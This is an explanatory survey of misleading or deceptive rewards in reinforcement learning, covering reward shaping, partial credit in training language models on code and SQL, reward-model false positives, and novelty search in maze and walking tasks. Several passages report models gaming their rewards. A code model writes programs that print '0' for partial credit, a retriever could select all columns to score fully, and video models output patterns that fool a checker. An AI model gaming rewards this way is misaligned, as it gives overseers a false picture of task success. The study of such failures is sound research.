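|---|---|---|
| None | −785 | −185 |
| Further right | −379 | −290 |
| Higher up | −594 | −182 |
| Vote of both | −331 | −180 |

The flawed potential more than halved the number of steps at first, but by the end the car needed about 105 more steps than without shaping. The theorem guarantees that this difference would eventually disappear, but 100 episodes were not enough. The learning rate was tuned separately for each learner and was half as high for this one, which may explain part of the delay.

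To combine the hints, they trained a separate learner on each potential and had the learners vote. Each learner ranked the actions, and the agent took the action with the highest total. The agent followed the rightward hint while it was useful and the height hint later on. When they added a third potential for speed, which was better than the others throughout, voting finished at −162, compared with −150 for the speed potential alone. Voting is therefore a reasonable precaution for a designer who has several hints and doesn't know which to trust.

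A designer might instead remove a hint once the agent no longer needs it. This can mislead the agent, because a shaped agent's estimates have the potential subtracted from them. Suppose an agent in the seven-cell row has learned the best policy. Its highest estimate is 9 − 0 = 9 in cell 6 and 10 − 10 = 0 in cell 7. If the shaping rewards suddenly stop, its next move from cell 6 to cell 7 appears to be worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, while it still rates staying in cell 6 at 8.1. The next time it reaches cell 6, it stays there, so removing the hint has created a new false hill. Wiewiora's equivalence shows that adding Φ(s) to every estimate in the table at the moment the shaping stops fixes this. Müller and Kudenko raise the same concern about potentials that change during training, and leave how to reuse the old estimates to future work.

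The most direct defence is to learn how much weight to give a hint. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues do this with an algorithm called BARFI. An inner loop trains a policy on a weighted mixture of the task's reward, the hint and a learned extra term. An outer loop scores the resulting policy on the task's reward alone and adjusts the weights to improve that score. The outer loop also favours mixtures that work with a low discount factor, since these give the agent useful feedback right away.

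The experiments compared BARFI with simply adding the hint to the reward, and with a variant of potential-based shaping. The good hints rewarded the agent for copying an effective policy, while the harmful hint rewarded it for copying a particularly bad one. The maximum score in Cart Pole is 500.

| Method | Cart Pole, good hint | Cart Pole, harmful hint | Mountain Car, good hint | Mountain Car, hint for speed |
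|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hint added to the reward | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-style difference of hints | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row shows poor results for potentials, but the theorem does not cover hints that depend on the action. The variant gives a reward of γ times the next hint minus the current one. An agent that gets the same bonus at every step for copying the good policy therefore loses a little each time, so the good hint becomes a penalty. The same reversal happens to help with the harmful hint. Speed depends only on the state, so the theorem does cover it, and Müller and Kudenko's agents learned Mountain Car with a speed potential. But those agents used Q-learning. The speed potential may have failed here because a potential cannot change a policy gradient on average.

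BARFI was the only method that did well in all four columns. In a grid world that gave 100 for reaching the goal and a misleading 50 for every visit to the centre, it learned to penalise visits to the centre, which an agent could otherwise have kept revisiting for reward. It lost a little performance when the hint was good, and it has to train policies repeatedly to find the weights. The outer loop also depends on the task's own reward, so if an agent following a bad hint never reaches the goal, the loop cannot detect that the hint is bad.

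## Partial credit and learned rewards in training large models

Designers usually give large language models dense rewards in the form of partial credit. A program that passes seven of ten tests earns 0.7, and a model that picks three of the four database columns it needs earns 0.75. Unlike the bonuses in potential-based shaping, this credit is not subtracted later, so the model can keep most of the reward without ever finishing the task.

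### How partial credit becomes a trap

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, illustrate the mechanism with a programming problem. Given a grid of integers, the program must return, for each cell, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One shortcut multiplies all the cells together and divides by each cell in turn. It passes 84% of the tests, then runs out of time because the numbers are so large. To pass the rest, the model has to switch to another algorithm, but a draft with one logical error can score much lower than the shortcut.

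Suppose a faulty draft passes 10% of the tests and a working one passes all of them. If a share s of the drafts work, and the model cannot tell in advance which ones, the new algorithm earns an average reward of 0.1 + 0.9s. This exceeds the shortcut's 0.84 only when s is above 82%. If only a full pass earned a reward, the shortcut would earn nothing, and the new algorithm would be better if any of its drafts worked.

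Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group where six shortcuts score 0.84 and two faulty drafts score 0.10, the shortcuts get an advantage of +0.58 and the drafts get −1.73. The update therefore moves the model away from the better algorithm. If only full passes were rewarded, all eight answers would score 0 and the model would not change.

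This reward is deceptive rather than open to hacking, because a correct program still earns the most. If the partial score were only weakly related to progress, the reward would be noisy instead. Most studies report only how often the final model succeeds, which is not enough to tell these cases apart.

### Credit for passing some of the tests

Li and colleagues trained three models with each kind of reward and tested them on 403 programming problems. They also tried RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the others and does not divide by σ. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

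| Model and algorithm | Full pass only, 1 attempt | Pass rate, 1 attempt | Full pass only, 16 attempts | Pass rate, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, partial credit sped up the first model's early learning, but the advantage disappeared. A two-point gap is only about eight problems, so no single row is strong evidence, but the stricter reward was ahead in all four rows when the model had 16 attempts.

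To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed at least one test. They made one small update with partial credit and measured whether the model became more likely to write a known correct solution. On average, the probability hardly changed, because some attempts pushed the model towards the solution and others pushed it away. A second language model then classified each failed attempt as either nearly correct or fundamentally wrong in its approach. Both kinds occurred in 318 problems, and in 116 of those the best fundamentally wrong attempt passed more tests than the best nearly correct one. This is good evidence that traps exist on individual problems. But across the whole training set, partial credit behaved more like noise, and the two rewards led to the same outcome on 97% of tasks.

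*Agnostics* (2025) reports a much clearer failure. Qwen3-4B learned to write Lua programs, and in two runs it received a reward of 0.2 for any program that finished without an error but gave a wrong answer. Its success rates on held-out problems were 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% when only correct programs earned a reward. On a second benchmark the gap was at most a few points, not much more than the variation between ordinary runs. During training, the model often announced a "draft" and then wrote a program that printed "0" regardless of the problem.

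*Agnostics* describes this as abuse of the reward, but it is a trap, because a correct program would have earned five times as much. A serious attempt that solves the problem with probability p and crashes with probability c earns p + 0.2(1 − p − c) on average. That exceeds the guaranteed 0.2 for printing "0" only if p is more than a quarter of c. For example, a model that crashes on 40% of its attempts has to solve more than 10% of the problems to earn more by trying.

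More generous partial credit makes this worse. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The share of tests passed determines the last 0.4. If wrong programs pass no tests and crashes happen only at run time, a serious attempt scores higher on average than printing "0" only when p, the chance of solving the problem, is greater than c, the chance of crashing, so the same model would have to solve more than 40% of the problems.

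Partial credit can still work if the designer corrects or withdraws it in time. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), rewarding the raw share of tests passed did worse than rewarding the final outcome, and so did a version that weighted tests by difficulty. A method that also corrected the weights for the density of tests did better. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct credit per test for 100 steps and then rewarded only full passes. The model improved faster and more steadily than one rewarded only for full passes from the start. Li and colleagues found no clear benefit from a similar switch after 256 of 768 steps, but their models could already solve many of the problems.

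### Choosing database columns

In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by querying a database. The model first acts as a retriever, selecting the relevant columns, and then as a generator, writing the query from those columns. Both roles share the same weights.

The retriever's sparse reward requires it to select exactly the set of columns that appears most often in the generator's recent successful queries. The dense alternative uses a pool of all column sets that have led to a correct query:

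reward = coverage − 0.5 × noise.

Coverage is the share of a set's columns that the retriever has selected, measured on whichever set in the pool gives the largest share. Noise is the share of selected columns that appear in no set.

Suppose the pool contains one set of four columns and the retriever has found three of them. It scores 0.75, although the generator cannot write a correct query without the fourth. Adding the right column raises the score to 1, while adding a wrong one lowers it to 0.75 − 0.5 × ¼ = 0.625. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it is right more than one time in three. Under the exact-match reward, three columns score 0, so a wrong guess cannot lower the score.

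The retriever can also hack the formula. If the pool contains several sets, the retriever can select every column in all of them and still score 1, even though this step is meant to remove unnecessary columns.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on 1,534 questions. To test the retriever separately, Chen and colleagues passed the columns it selected to another model that always wrote the queries.

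| Training | Whole pipeline | Retriever with a fixed query writer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Dense retriever reward | 62.1 | 62.3 |
| Exact-match retriever reward | 65.3 | 64.2 |

The exact-match reward improved the retriever by 2.7 points. The dense reward improved it by 0.8 and lowered the pipeline's score by 1.5 points, or 23 questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the retriever learned to make incomplete selections of columns, and call this reward hacking. Deception would be the better term, since an incomplete selection scores below a complete one. But a trap in the retriever would explain only its small gain, not why the pipeline got worse while the retriever got better. Their measurements support a different cause. Learning to select columns may have interfered with learning to write queries, because for much of training the dense reward made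 the retriever's gradients about twice as large as the generator's. The two rewards also had different targets, so the result cannot be attributed to density alone.

### Where dense rewards helped

In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed two to eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in order. The dense reward was the share of paragraphs in the right place, or zero if the answer omitted or repeated one. The sparse reward was 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise. On RULER, a benchmark for long texts, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct did about equally well with either reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M did much worse with the sparse reward, which Xiao and colleagues tentatively attribute to unstable training.

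This partial credit has no local optimum other than the correct order for a model that can swap any two paragraphs. If a position holds the wrong paragraph, swapping in the right one always raises the score, because the right one must have been out of place too. Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, and any wrong order can be corrected in at most seven swaps that each raise the score. For a partly correct program, there may be no similar series of edits.

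Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a five-billion-parameter video model, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In a maze, the dense reward multiplies a score for connecting the start to the goal by a score for respecting the walls. In FlowFree, the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill the grid. The dense reward there is

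0.15 × valid paths + 0.35 × dots preserved + 0.30 × connected colours + 0.20 × grid filled.

| Puzzle | Success before | After training on success only | After training on dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

The model generated 16 videos for each puzzle. If all puzzles of the same type were equally hard, 68% of the FlowFree groups would contain no success at the start of training, while almost every maze group would contain both successes and failures. The sparse FlowFree reward therefore varied too little within groups. The dense reward cannot have trapped the model completely, because it more than tripled the success rate, but the model still failed 92% of the puzzles. The results do not show whether it was stuck or needed more training. Zhu and colleagues saw reward hacking when they removed the penalty for departing from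 the original model: the videos contained implausible patterns that satisfied parts of the automatic checker.

### Does the starting success rate explain the pattern?

Whether a sparse reward fails depends largely on how often the model succeeds at the start of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained models to satisfy two constraints at once. When the models rarely satisfied both at the start, a binary reward taught both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Results were more consistent when early success was more common. Chen and colleagues, whose sparse reward did well, had kept only questions that the generator answered correctly in 2 to 14 of 16 attempts. *Physics-R1* (2026) also recommends a binary reward after selecting questions by difficulty. It found that its five-part dense reward gave credit for formatting that a model could get right without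 solving the physics.

Partial credit does not always help a model that starts with a low success rate. Qwen3-4B solved only 11% of Lua problems on one benchmark before training, yet it still did worse with partial credit than with a sparse reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that never produced the exact target text received a reward for getting close, measured by edit distance. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it still never produced an exact match. This was not reward hacking, because an exact match would have earned more, but the model may have been stuck or still learning. A model that started out better did worse on exact matches with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

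How the designer distributes credit also matters. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) trained agents on multi-turn tasks, with five runs for most rewards. A binary reward lowered the average score by 0.038 compared with the untrained model. A dense reward applied uniformly raised it by 0.041, and rounding that reward to 0, 0.5 or 1 kept nearly all the gain. Concentrating the dense reward on individual turns lowered the score by 0.012. Scores varied by about 0.1 between runs with the same reward, so these small differences are uncertain.

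The success rate is therefore mainly useful for judging whether a sparse reward is likely to give any feedback. How well partial credit would replace that reward depends on whether raising the partial score brings the model closer to a complete answer, as it does when paragraphs move into their correct places.

A dense reward can also perform worse without being misleading, because it takes too much compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared rewards in 1,668 training runs on six models. One dense reward scored each reasoning step by generating several continuations from it, and these continuations made up 91% of all the text generated. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was ahead of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates but finished 14.3 percentage points behind when both could generate the same amount of text.

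### False positives from vision-language models

When no program can check success, a vision-language model can compare a video of the agent with a written instruction. It turns both into lists of numbers and rewards the agent if the lists are similar. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, such models still gave high scores when the video ran backwards, the instruction had "do not" added, or two tasks were in the wrong order.

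Such rewards for the wrong behaviour, known as false positives, are especially harmful near a dead end, because a failed attempt often looks much like a successful one. Suppose an agent has to jump to a rope, and earns 1 for catching it but 0.1 for falling off the cliff beside it. Falling on purpose earns more on average until the agent catches the rope at least one time in ten.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tested this in 2024 with simulated rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the agent had to cross three rooms and leave through a door. All the agents in the table used PPO and a bonus for unfamiliar observations. The last column measures total reward during training, so it is higher for agents that learn faster.

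| Added reward | Success rate | Reward over training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Each subgoal, in the right order | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also a little for coming near a subgoal | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Subgoals in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Agents fell off cliffs more often when they were rewarded for coming near a subgoal. When they were rewarded for subgoals in any order, they kept trying to walk to the final door without the key. Completing every subgoal would still have earned the most, so the last row shows a trap. Leaving out the added rewards did far less harm than giving them in the wrong places.

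The proposed correction, BiMI, rewards each instruction only once, and only if the similarity score passes a strict threshold. It also subtracts how often the previous policy appeared to fulfil that instruction, so a signal that fires all the time adds little reward. The next table shows its effect on one of the study's two reward models in three games.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
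|---|---|---|---|
| Original similarity reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Exploration bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI lowered the score in Crafter, where the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking to survive and BiMI's correction penalises frequent rewards. BiMI alone never beat the exploration bonus, and combining the two gave a clear advantage only in Montezuma's Revenge. These experiments also cannot distinguish traps from reward hacking, because the original reward for an instruction accumulated up to a cap, and an agent could collect the full amount without following the instruction.

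### Progress rewards for robots

Robot reward models from 2025 and 2026, including *DenseReward* and one by Tan and colleagues, are designed to give failed attempts low scores. Tan and colleagues' shaping potential also stops the robot from gaining reward by stalling, but a mistaken score can still create a trap. Suppose the model rates a jammed peg at 0.9 and a peg held clear of the hole at 0.6. With the shaping potential and no discounting, the robot loses 0.3 for lifting the peg and gains 0.4 for then inserting it correctly, so finishing is better than staying jammed but requires accepting a loss first.

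Tan and colleagues' robot learned to succeed on nearly every attempt, so no such trap kept it from completing its task. The gripper-distance test in *DenseReward* cannot show whether a robot trained on that reward would finish a task, get stuck beside the object or exploit an error in the score.

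## Novelty search and its maze and walking experiments

Novelty search ignores the score when selecting candidates, whereas the remedies described so far correct a misleading score, add something to it or learn how far to trust it. Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* because an objective function can prevent a search from reaching its objective. Their algorithm selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, so it doesn't favor a dead end for being near the goal. Once a few candidates have ended up there, it favors candidates that end up elsewhere.

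The main evidence comes from *Abandoning Objectives*, in which Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on two mazes and a walking robot. Novelty search did better than a distance-based reward on all three tasks, but it failed almost completely when they removed two of a maze's outer walls.

### How the algorithm works

Most evolutionary algorithms need only a few changes to search for novelty:

1. Choose a behaviour descriptor, the numbers that summarise what a candidate did, and a way to measure the distance between two descriptors. For a maze robot, the descriptor can be the two coordinates of its final position.
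2. Run every candidate and record its descriptor.
3. Find each candidate's k nearest neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest novelty, using the usual crossover and mutation.
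6. Stop when a candidate reaches the goal. Only this step uses the goal.

To see how this changes the search in the seven-cell row, suppose earlier candidates ended in cells 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and k = 3.

| Final cell | Reward | Distances to the three nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 0 | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 |
| 7 | 10 | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 |

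From cell 3 to cell 6 the reward falls but the novelty rises, so selecting for novelty leads the search across the dip that trapped the Q-learning agent and towards the best cell. Novelty rises equally in both directions from cell 3, so cell 1 scores as high as cell 5. But cell 1 is the end of the row, and after several candidates have ended there, it is no longer novel and only the right-hand side is still unexplored.

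Lehman and Stanley argue that a search can ignore the goal without having to try every possible neural network. The number of possible networks is practically unlimited, but a maze robot can end in only so many places. All networks that bring the robot to the same place count as one behaviour, so the search has far less to cover than the number of networks suggests.

### NEAT

*Abandoning Objectives* used NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) for both novelty search and objective-based search in every comparison. NEAT evolves the structure of a neural network together with the strengths of its connections. It starts with small networks and occasionally adds a node or a connection. It labels each addition so that crossover can match the corresponding parts of two parents. It also groups similar networks into species and limits competition between them, which gives a new structure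 time to improve. Because the networks start small, novelty search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

### Two mazes

The simulated robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicate the rough direction of the goal. Its network controls steering and speed. The search therefore has to find a network that can drive the robot through the maze, which is harder than finding a route on a map.

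The reward in the comparison was a constant minus the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal. In the medium maze, the robot has to weave past dead ends close to the goal. To reach the goal in the hard maze, it must first pass through areas that score much lower than that maze's dead end. A run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal. Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, and included a control that selected parents at random.

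| Selection by | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Distance to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, the distance reward was useful but slow. On the hard maze, it was no better than random selection, while novelty search needed an average of 35,109 evaluations in its successful runs. A later passage in the paper reports 4 successes for the distance reward instead of 3, but Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, again report 3. Both counts are far below novelty search's 39 successes.

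With the distance reward, the robots' final positions clustered around the local optima, while novelty search spread them fairly evenly across the maze. NEAT already protects variety among networks, but the distance-based search still got stuck in dead ends because networks with different structures can all steer the robot into the same corner. Novelty search also found smaller networks. On the medium maze, its solutions had 25 connections on average, compared with 67 for the distance reward.

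### Changing the archive and the descriptor

Lehman and Stanley then changed one part of the algorithm at a time and reran it on the hard maze, with 40 runs for each setting.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Archive keeps only the latest 250 entries | Solved in all 40 runs, after 38,324 evaluations on average |
| Descriptor records 200 positions along the way | Still solved consistently, with no significant slowdown |
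| Final position rounded to a 4-by-4 grid | Solved after 117,107 evaluations on average |
| Final distance to the goal as the descriptor | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |

The archive is meant to keep the search from returning to places it has already explored, but a limited archive was enough here. Capping its size also limits the computation needed to find nearest neighbours.

Recording 200 positions gives a descriptor with 400 numbers. With so many possible behaviours, the search could get lost in pointless variations. Lehman and Stanley think NEAT prevents this by trying simple networks first, because chaotic paths usually require complicated ones. It probably also helps that the numbers are closely related. A robot cannot be in one corner at one moment and the opposite corner the next, so the paths it can take fill only a small part of the 400-dimensional space.

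Novelty search worked surprisingly well with coarse descriptors. The researchers tried 24 grids, the coarsest with four squares, and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably, and even the slowest, the 4-by-4 grid, worked far better than the distance reward. A robot that reached a new square still counted as novel, so the search could continue from there.

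When the descriptor is the distance to the goal, all points on a circle around the goal count as the same behaviour, so a robot on the correct route can look identical to one in a dead end. If many robots have already reached that distance in the dead end, the one on the correct route gets no novelty reward. This explains why the number of successful runs fell from 39 to 11.

Lehman and Stanley still call 11 successes significantly better than the distance reward, using the count of 4 and a one-sided test. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time, or about 4% with the count of 3. The discrepancy between the counts therefore matters, and the evidence that novelty of fitness alone helps is fairly weak.

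### Removing the outer walls

In another test, Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so the robot could drive into the empty space outside. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and the distance reward in 2 of 100, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Novelty search's success rate dropped from 98% to 5%, even though the start, the goal and the robot were the same as before. Outside the maze, a robot can end in a new place simply by leaving in a slightly different direction, so it scores well for novelty without learning how to get around a wall. Inside a closed maze, robots soon reach the easy places and can then reach new ones only by steering better, so the walls provide some of the guidance that a reward would otherwise have to provide.

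The size of the space strongly affects the chance of reaching the goal. In a later reconstruction, the closed maze measures 200 by 200 units and the goal area has a radius of five, so if final positions were spread evenly across the maze, roughly one in 500 would be a success. If the robot could end anywhere within 500 units of its start, only about one in 10,000 would be. The search would also spend most of its effort in areas where there is nothing useful to learn.

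The distance reward did no better in the open maze, so novelty search's failure there is no reason to return to the distance reward. But the failure does limit the conclusions we can draw from the other results. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search suits tasks where the environment restricts what a candidate can do. They give pattern classification as a counterexample, because nothing comparable to walls or physics limits how a classifier can label its inputs.

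Minimal criteria novelty search, introduced in 2010, supplies such limits artificially. Candidates have to meet a basic requirement before their novelty counts. In the open maze, for instance, a designer could require the robot to finish inside the original boundary. The idea comes from natural evolution, where organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce. In two maze experiments, this version found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or a fitness-based search. However, the designer has to know which behaviours are safe to exclude. A criterion that is too strict could rule out the stepping stones the search needs.

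In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes together with the agents that solve them. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful routes. The experiment shows that minimal criteria can keep a search productive, but it cannot show whether they help a search reach a fixed goal, because it had none.

### A walking robot

Walking is a harder test because small changes to a bad gait usually make the robot fall in another way. Lehman and Stanley simulated a two-legged robot with six movable joint axes and no upper body. Its network received only two inputs, one for each foot, which indicated whether that foot was touching the ground. Each attempt ended when the robot fell or after 15 simulated seconds.

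The fitness was the square of the distance travelled. This reward can be deceptive because early candidates can increase it by lunging forward and falling as far away as possible. A candidate that swings its legs rhythmically can already do part of what walking requires, but it scores poorly if it falls sooner. Novelty search used the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second of the attempt, which gives 30 numbers. If the robot fell, the remaining entries repeated the position where it fell.

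| Over 50 runs | Novelty | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the best walker | 4.04 m | 2.88 m |
| Standard deviation | 2.57 m | 1.04 m |
| Longest walk in any run | 13.7 m | 6.8 m |
| Average connections in the network | 88 | 273 |

Only three of the 50 runs with the distance reward produced a robot that walked more than four metres, the average for novelty search. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. More than 40% of the distance runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search was ahead even early in the runs, when one might expect a greedy search to do better.

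The difference between the averages is unlikely to be due to chance, but the descriptor biased novelty search towards robots that travelled far. Lehman and Stanley squared each offset from the starting point, keeping its sign, and then added up the squared differences between two robots' descriptors. If two robots walk in the same direction and are at 1 metre and 0 metres, their squared offsets differ by 1, which adds 1 to the distance between their descriptors. If they are at 4 metres and 3 metres, their squared offsets differ by 16 − 9 = 7, which adds 49, even though they are still one metre apart.

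The squaring was meant to match the fitness function. The experiment still shows that this novelty score worked better than distance alone, but it is weaker evidence that a search can ignore distance altogether. A test with unsquared positions would show whether the advantage depends on the squaring.

A student's course report, *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, found the opposite result. NEAT with an ordinary fitness function beat novelty search by a wide margin in every experiment. Novelty search performed poorly throughout, possibly because of the set-up. The report is only weak evidence against the original result, but it shows that novelty search can fail on a walking task.

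### Does the descriptor contain the answer?

The maze task is to reach a particular place, and the descriptor records which place the robot reached. A search that keeps finding new places will eventually reach the goal, so a critic could say that the choice of descriptor builds the solution into the search.

Lehman and Stanley reply that the comparison is fair because both scores depend only on the robot's final position, and NEAT had the same settings in both cases. The distance reward even had an advantage, since it used the goal's location. For the walking robot, novelty search did receive extra information, since it used positions throughout the attempt. They argue that a fitness function could not have used these positions without favouring a particular style of walking.

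The reply shows that novelty search did not win the maze comparison by using better measurements, but the designer still had to know that final position was the right thing to vary. Lehman and Stanley advise that the descriptor should capture the kinds of behaviour the designer hopes to distinguish. A poor descriptor cut the number of successes from 39 to 11.

The problem is easier to see in a single 20-bit trap whose best string is all ones. If the descriptor is the number of ones, there are only 21 behaviours, and each added 1 can produce a new behaviour, so novelty search should reach the best string easily. If the best string is instead an unknown mixture of ten ones and ten zeros, the same descriptor gives all 184,756 strings with ten ones the same behaviour, and novelty search does not favour the right one. Using the whole string as the descriptor would separate them, but the search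 would then have about a million behaviours to explore and no indication of which matter.

The descriptor for the first trap works because the best string happens to lie at one end of the range. In the maze, the designer knows that the goal is a place but doesn't have to know the route. This is an advantage over a dense reward, which has to score the steps along the route correctly, but it only applies when the designer can name a small set of features that distinguish success from failure.

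### Replications and randomly generated mazes

Mouret repeated the maze experiments in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm that started from random network structures instead of small ones and did not group networks into species as NEAT does. According to Lehman and Stanley, selecting for novelty alone again found solutions fastest, while adding fitness gave more exact ones. The success of novelty search in the mazes therefore does not depend on NEAT. Mouret also found that measuring novelty against both the population and the archive worked better than using the archive alone.

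The same mazes became a common test for later methods. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) added a human guide and acknowledged the possible objection that a person can see the way through. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) combined features of both mazes into a harder one. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses other deceptive mazes, again with final position as the descriptor. Repeated use of mazes makes results easier to compare, but much of the evidence therefore comes from tasks in which a good descriptor is obvious.

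To test a wider range of mazes, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 at random for their second 2011 publication. They evolved small programs rather than neural networks, using commands such as "turn left" and "move forward" and checks for a wall or the goal ahead. They ran novelty search, the distance reward and random selection ten times each on every maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the other two and made better use of additional generations. But all three methods did worse as the shortest route got longer, and they reliably solved hardly any mazes with a route of more than 80 squares. Novelty search removes the false attraction of dead ends, but it still has difficulty discovering a long sequence of correct decisions.

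### Surprise search

A novelty score discourages a search from returning to places it has already explored, even if it now has better networks to explore them with. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) proposed rewarding behaviour that differs from predictions based on recent trends. Their algorithm groups the final positions in each of the last two generations into clusters. It pairs the clusters across the two generations and predicts where the next generation will end by extending each cluster's movement one more step. If a cluster's centre moved from 40 to 50 along one axis, the prediction is 60. A robot's score is the average distance from its final position to the nearest one or two predictions.

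Gravina and colleagues reran the medium and hard mazes and added two harder ones, with 100 runs per method. Their results largely matched the original ones. On the medium maze, novelty search took 19,814 evaluations on average, close to the 18,274 in the original study. The distance reward failed in 29 runs, but these runs stopped after 75,000 evaluations instead of the original 250,000. The next table lists the number of successful runs on the other three mazes.

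| Maze | Shortest route, units | Distance to goal | Novelty | Surprise | Surprise without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 360 | Far below 61 | 93 | 99 | 61 |
| Very hard | 442 | 0 | 85 | 99 | 88 |
| Extremely hard | 552 | 0 | 48 | 67 | 39 |

The version without prediction rewards distance from the current generation's clusters and has no archive. It was about as good as novelty search on the very hard maze but clearly worse on the hard one. Another control, which used random points as its predictions, performed poorly. The predictions therefore seem to help, although Gravina and colleagues say they lack direct evidence of why. One possible reason is that surprise search can return to an old area with a new network.

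Part of surprise search's lead may come from tuning. Before the main runs, the researchers tried six settings per maze for novelty search and about 24 for surprise search. They reduced this problem in a second experiment, where they fixed the settings and ran each method 50 times on each of 60 new generated mazes. Surprise search had more successes than novelty search on 40% of the mazes and fewer on 8%.

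The distance reward was also at less of a disadvantage in the new mazes. Novelty search beat it on 40% of them, lost to it on 15% and tied on 45%. Novelty search averaged 76,225 evaluations per success, compared with 84,398 for the distance reward. The gap of 39 to 3 in the original hard maze is therefore typical of a maze built to deceive, and much larger than the usual gap in a randomly generated one. Mazes where the distance reward often failed also tended to be hard for novelty search and surprise search.

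### BEACON

All these methods need thousands of attempts, which is impractical if each attempt is a slow simulation or a physical experiment. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) reduces the number by predicting a candidate's behaviour from its parameters before running it. It trains a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to make these predictions. It then draws one set of predictions by posterior sampling and runs the candidate whose predicted behaviour is furthest from its ten nearest neighbours among the behaviours seen so far.

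In one test, Tang and colleagues used a deceptive maze in which a ball has 300 time steps to reach a goal. A controller with eight adjustable numbers steers the ball, and the descriptor is again the ball's final position. They compared BEACON with other forms of novelty search and with a method that used the same kind of statistical model to predict the reward, which measured how much closer the ball had got to the goal. BEACON was the only method that solved the maze in all 20 repetitions.

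The comparison with the reward-predicting method is the most informative because both methods could learn from a statistical model and differed mainly in what they searched for. In this maze, searching for new final positions was more reliable than searching for a higher reward. BEACON also did better than evolutionary novelty search, so how a method searches for new behaviour also matters. BEACON was allowed at most a few hundred attempts, far fewer than the 35,109 evaluations in the original hard maze, but the numbers are not directly comparable because BEACON's controller was much simpler.

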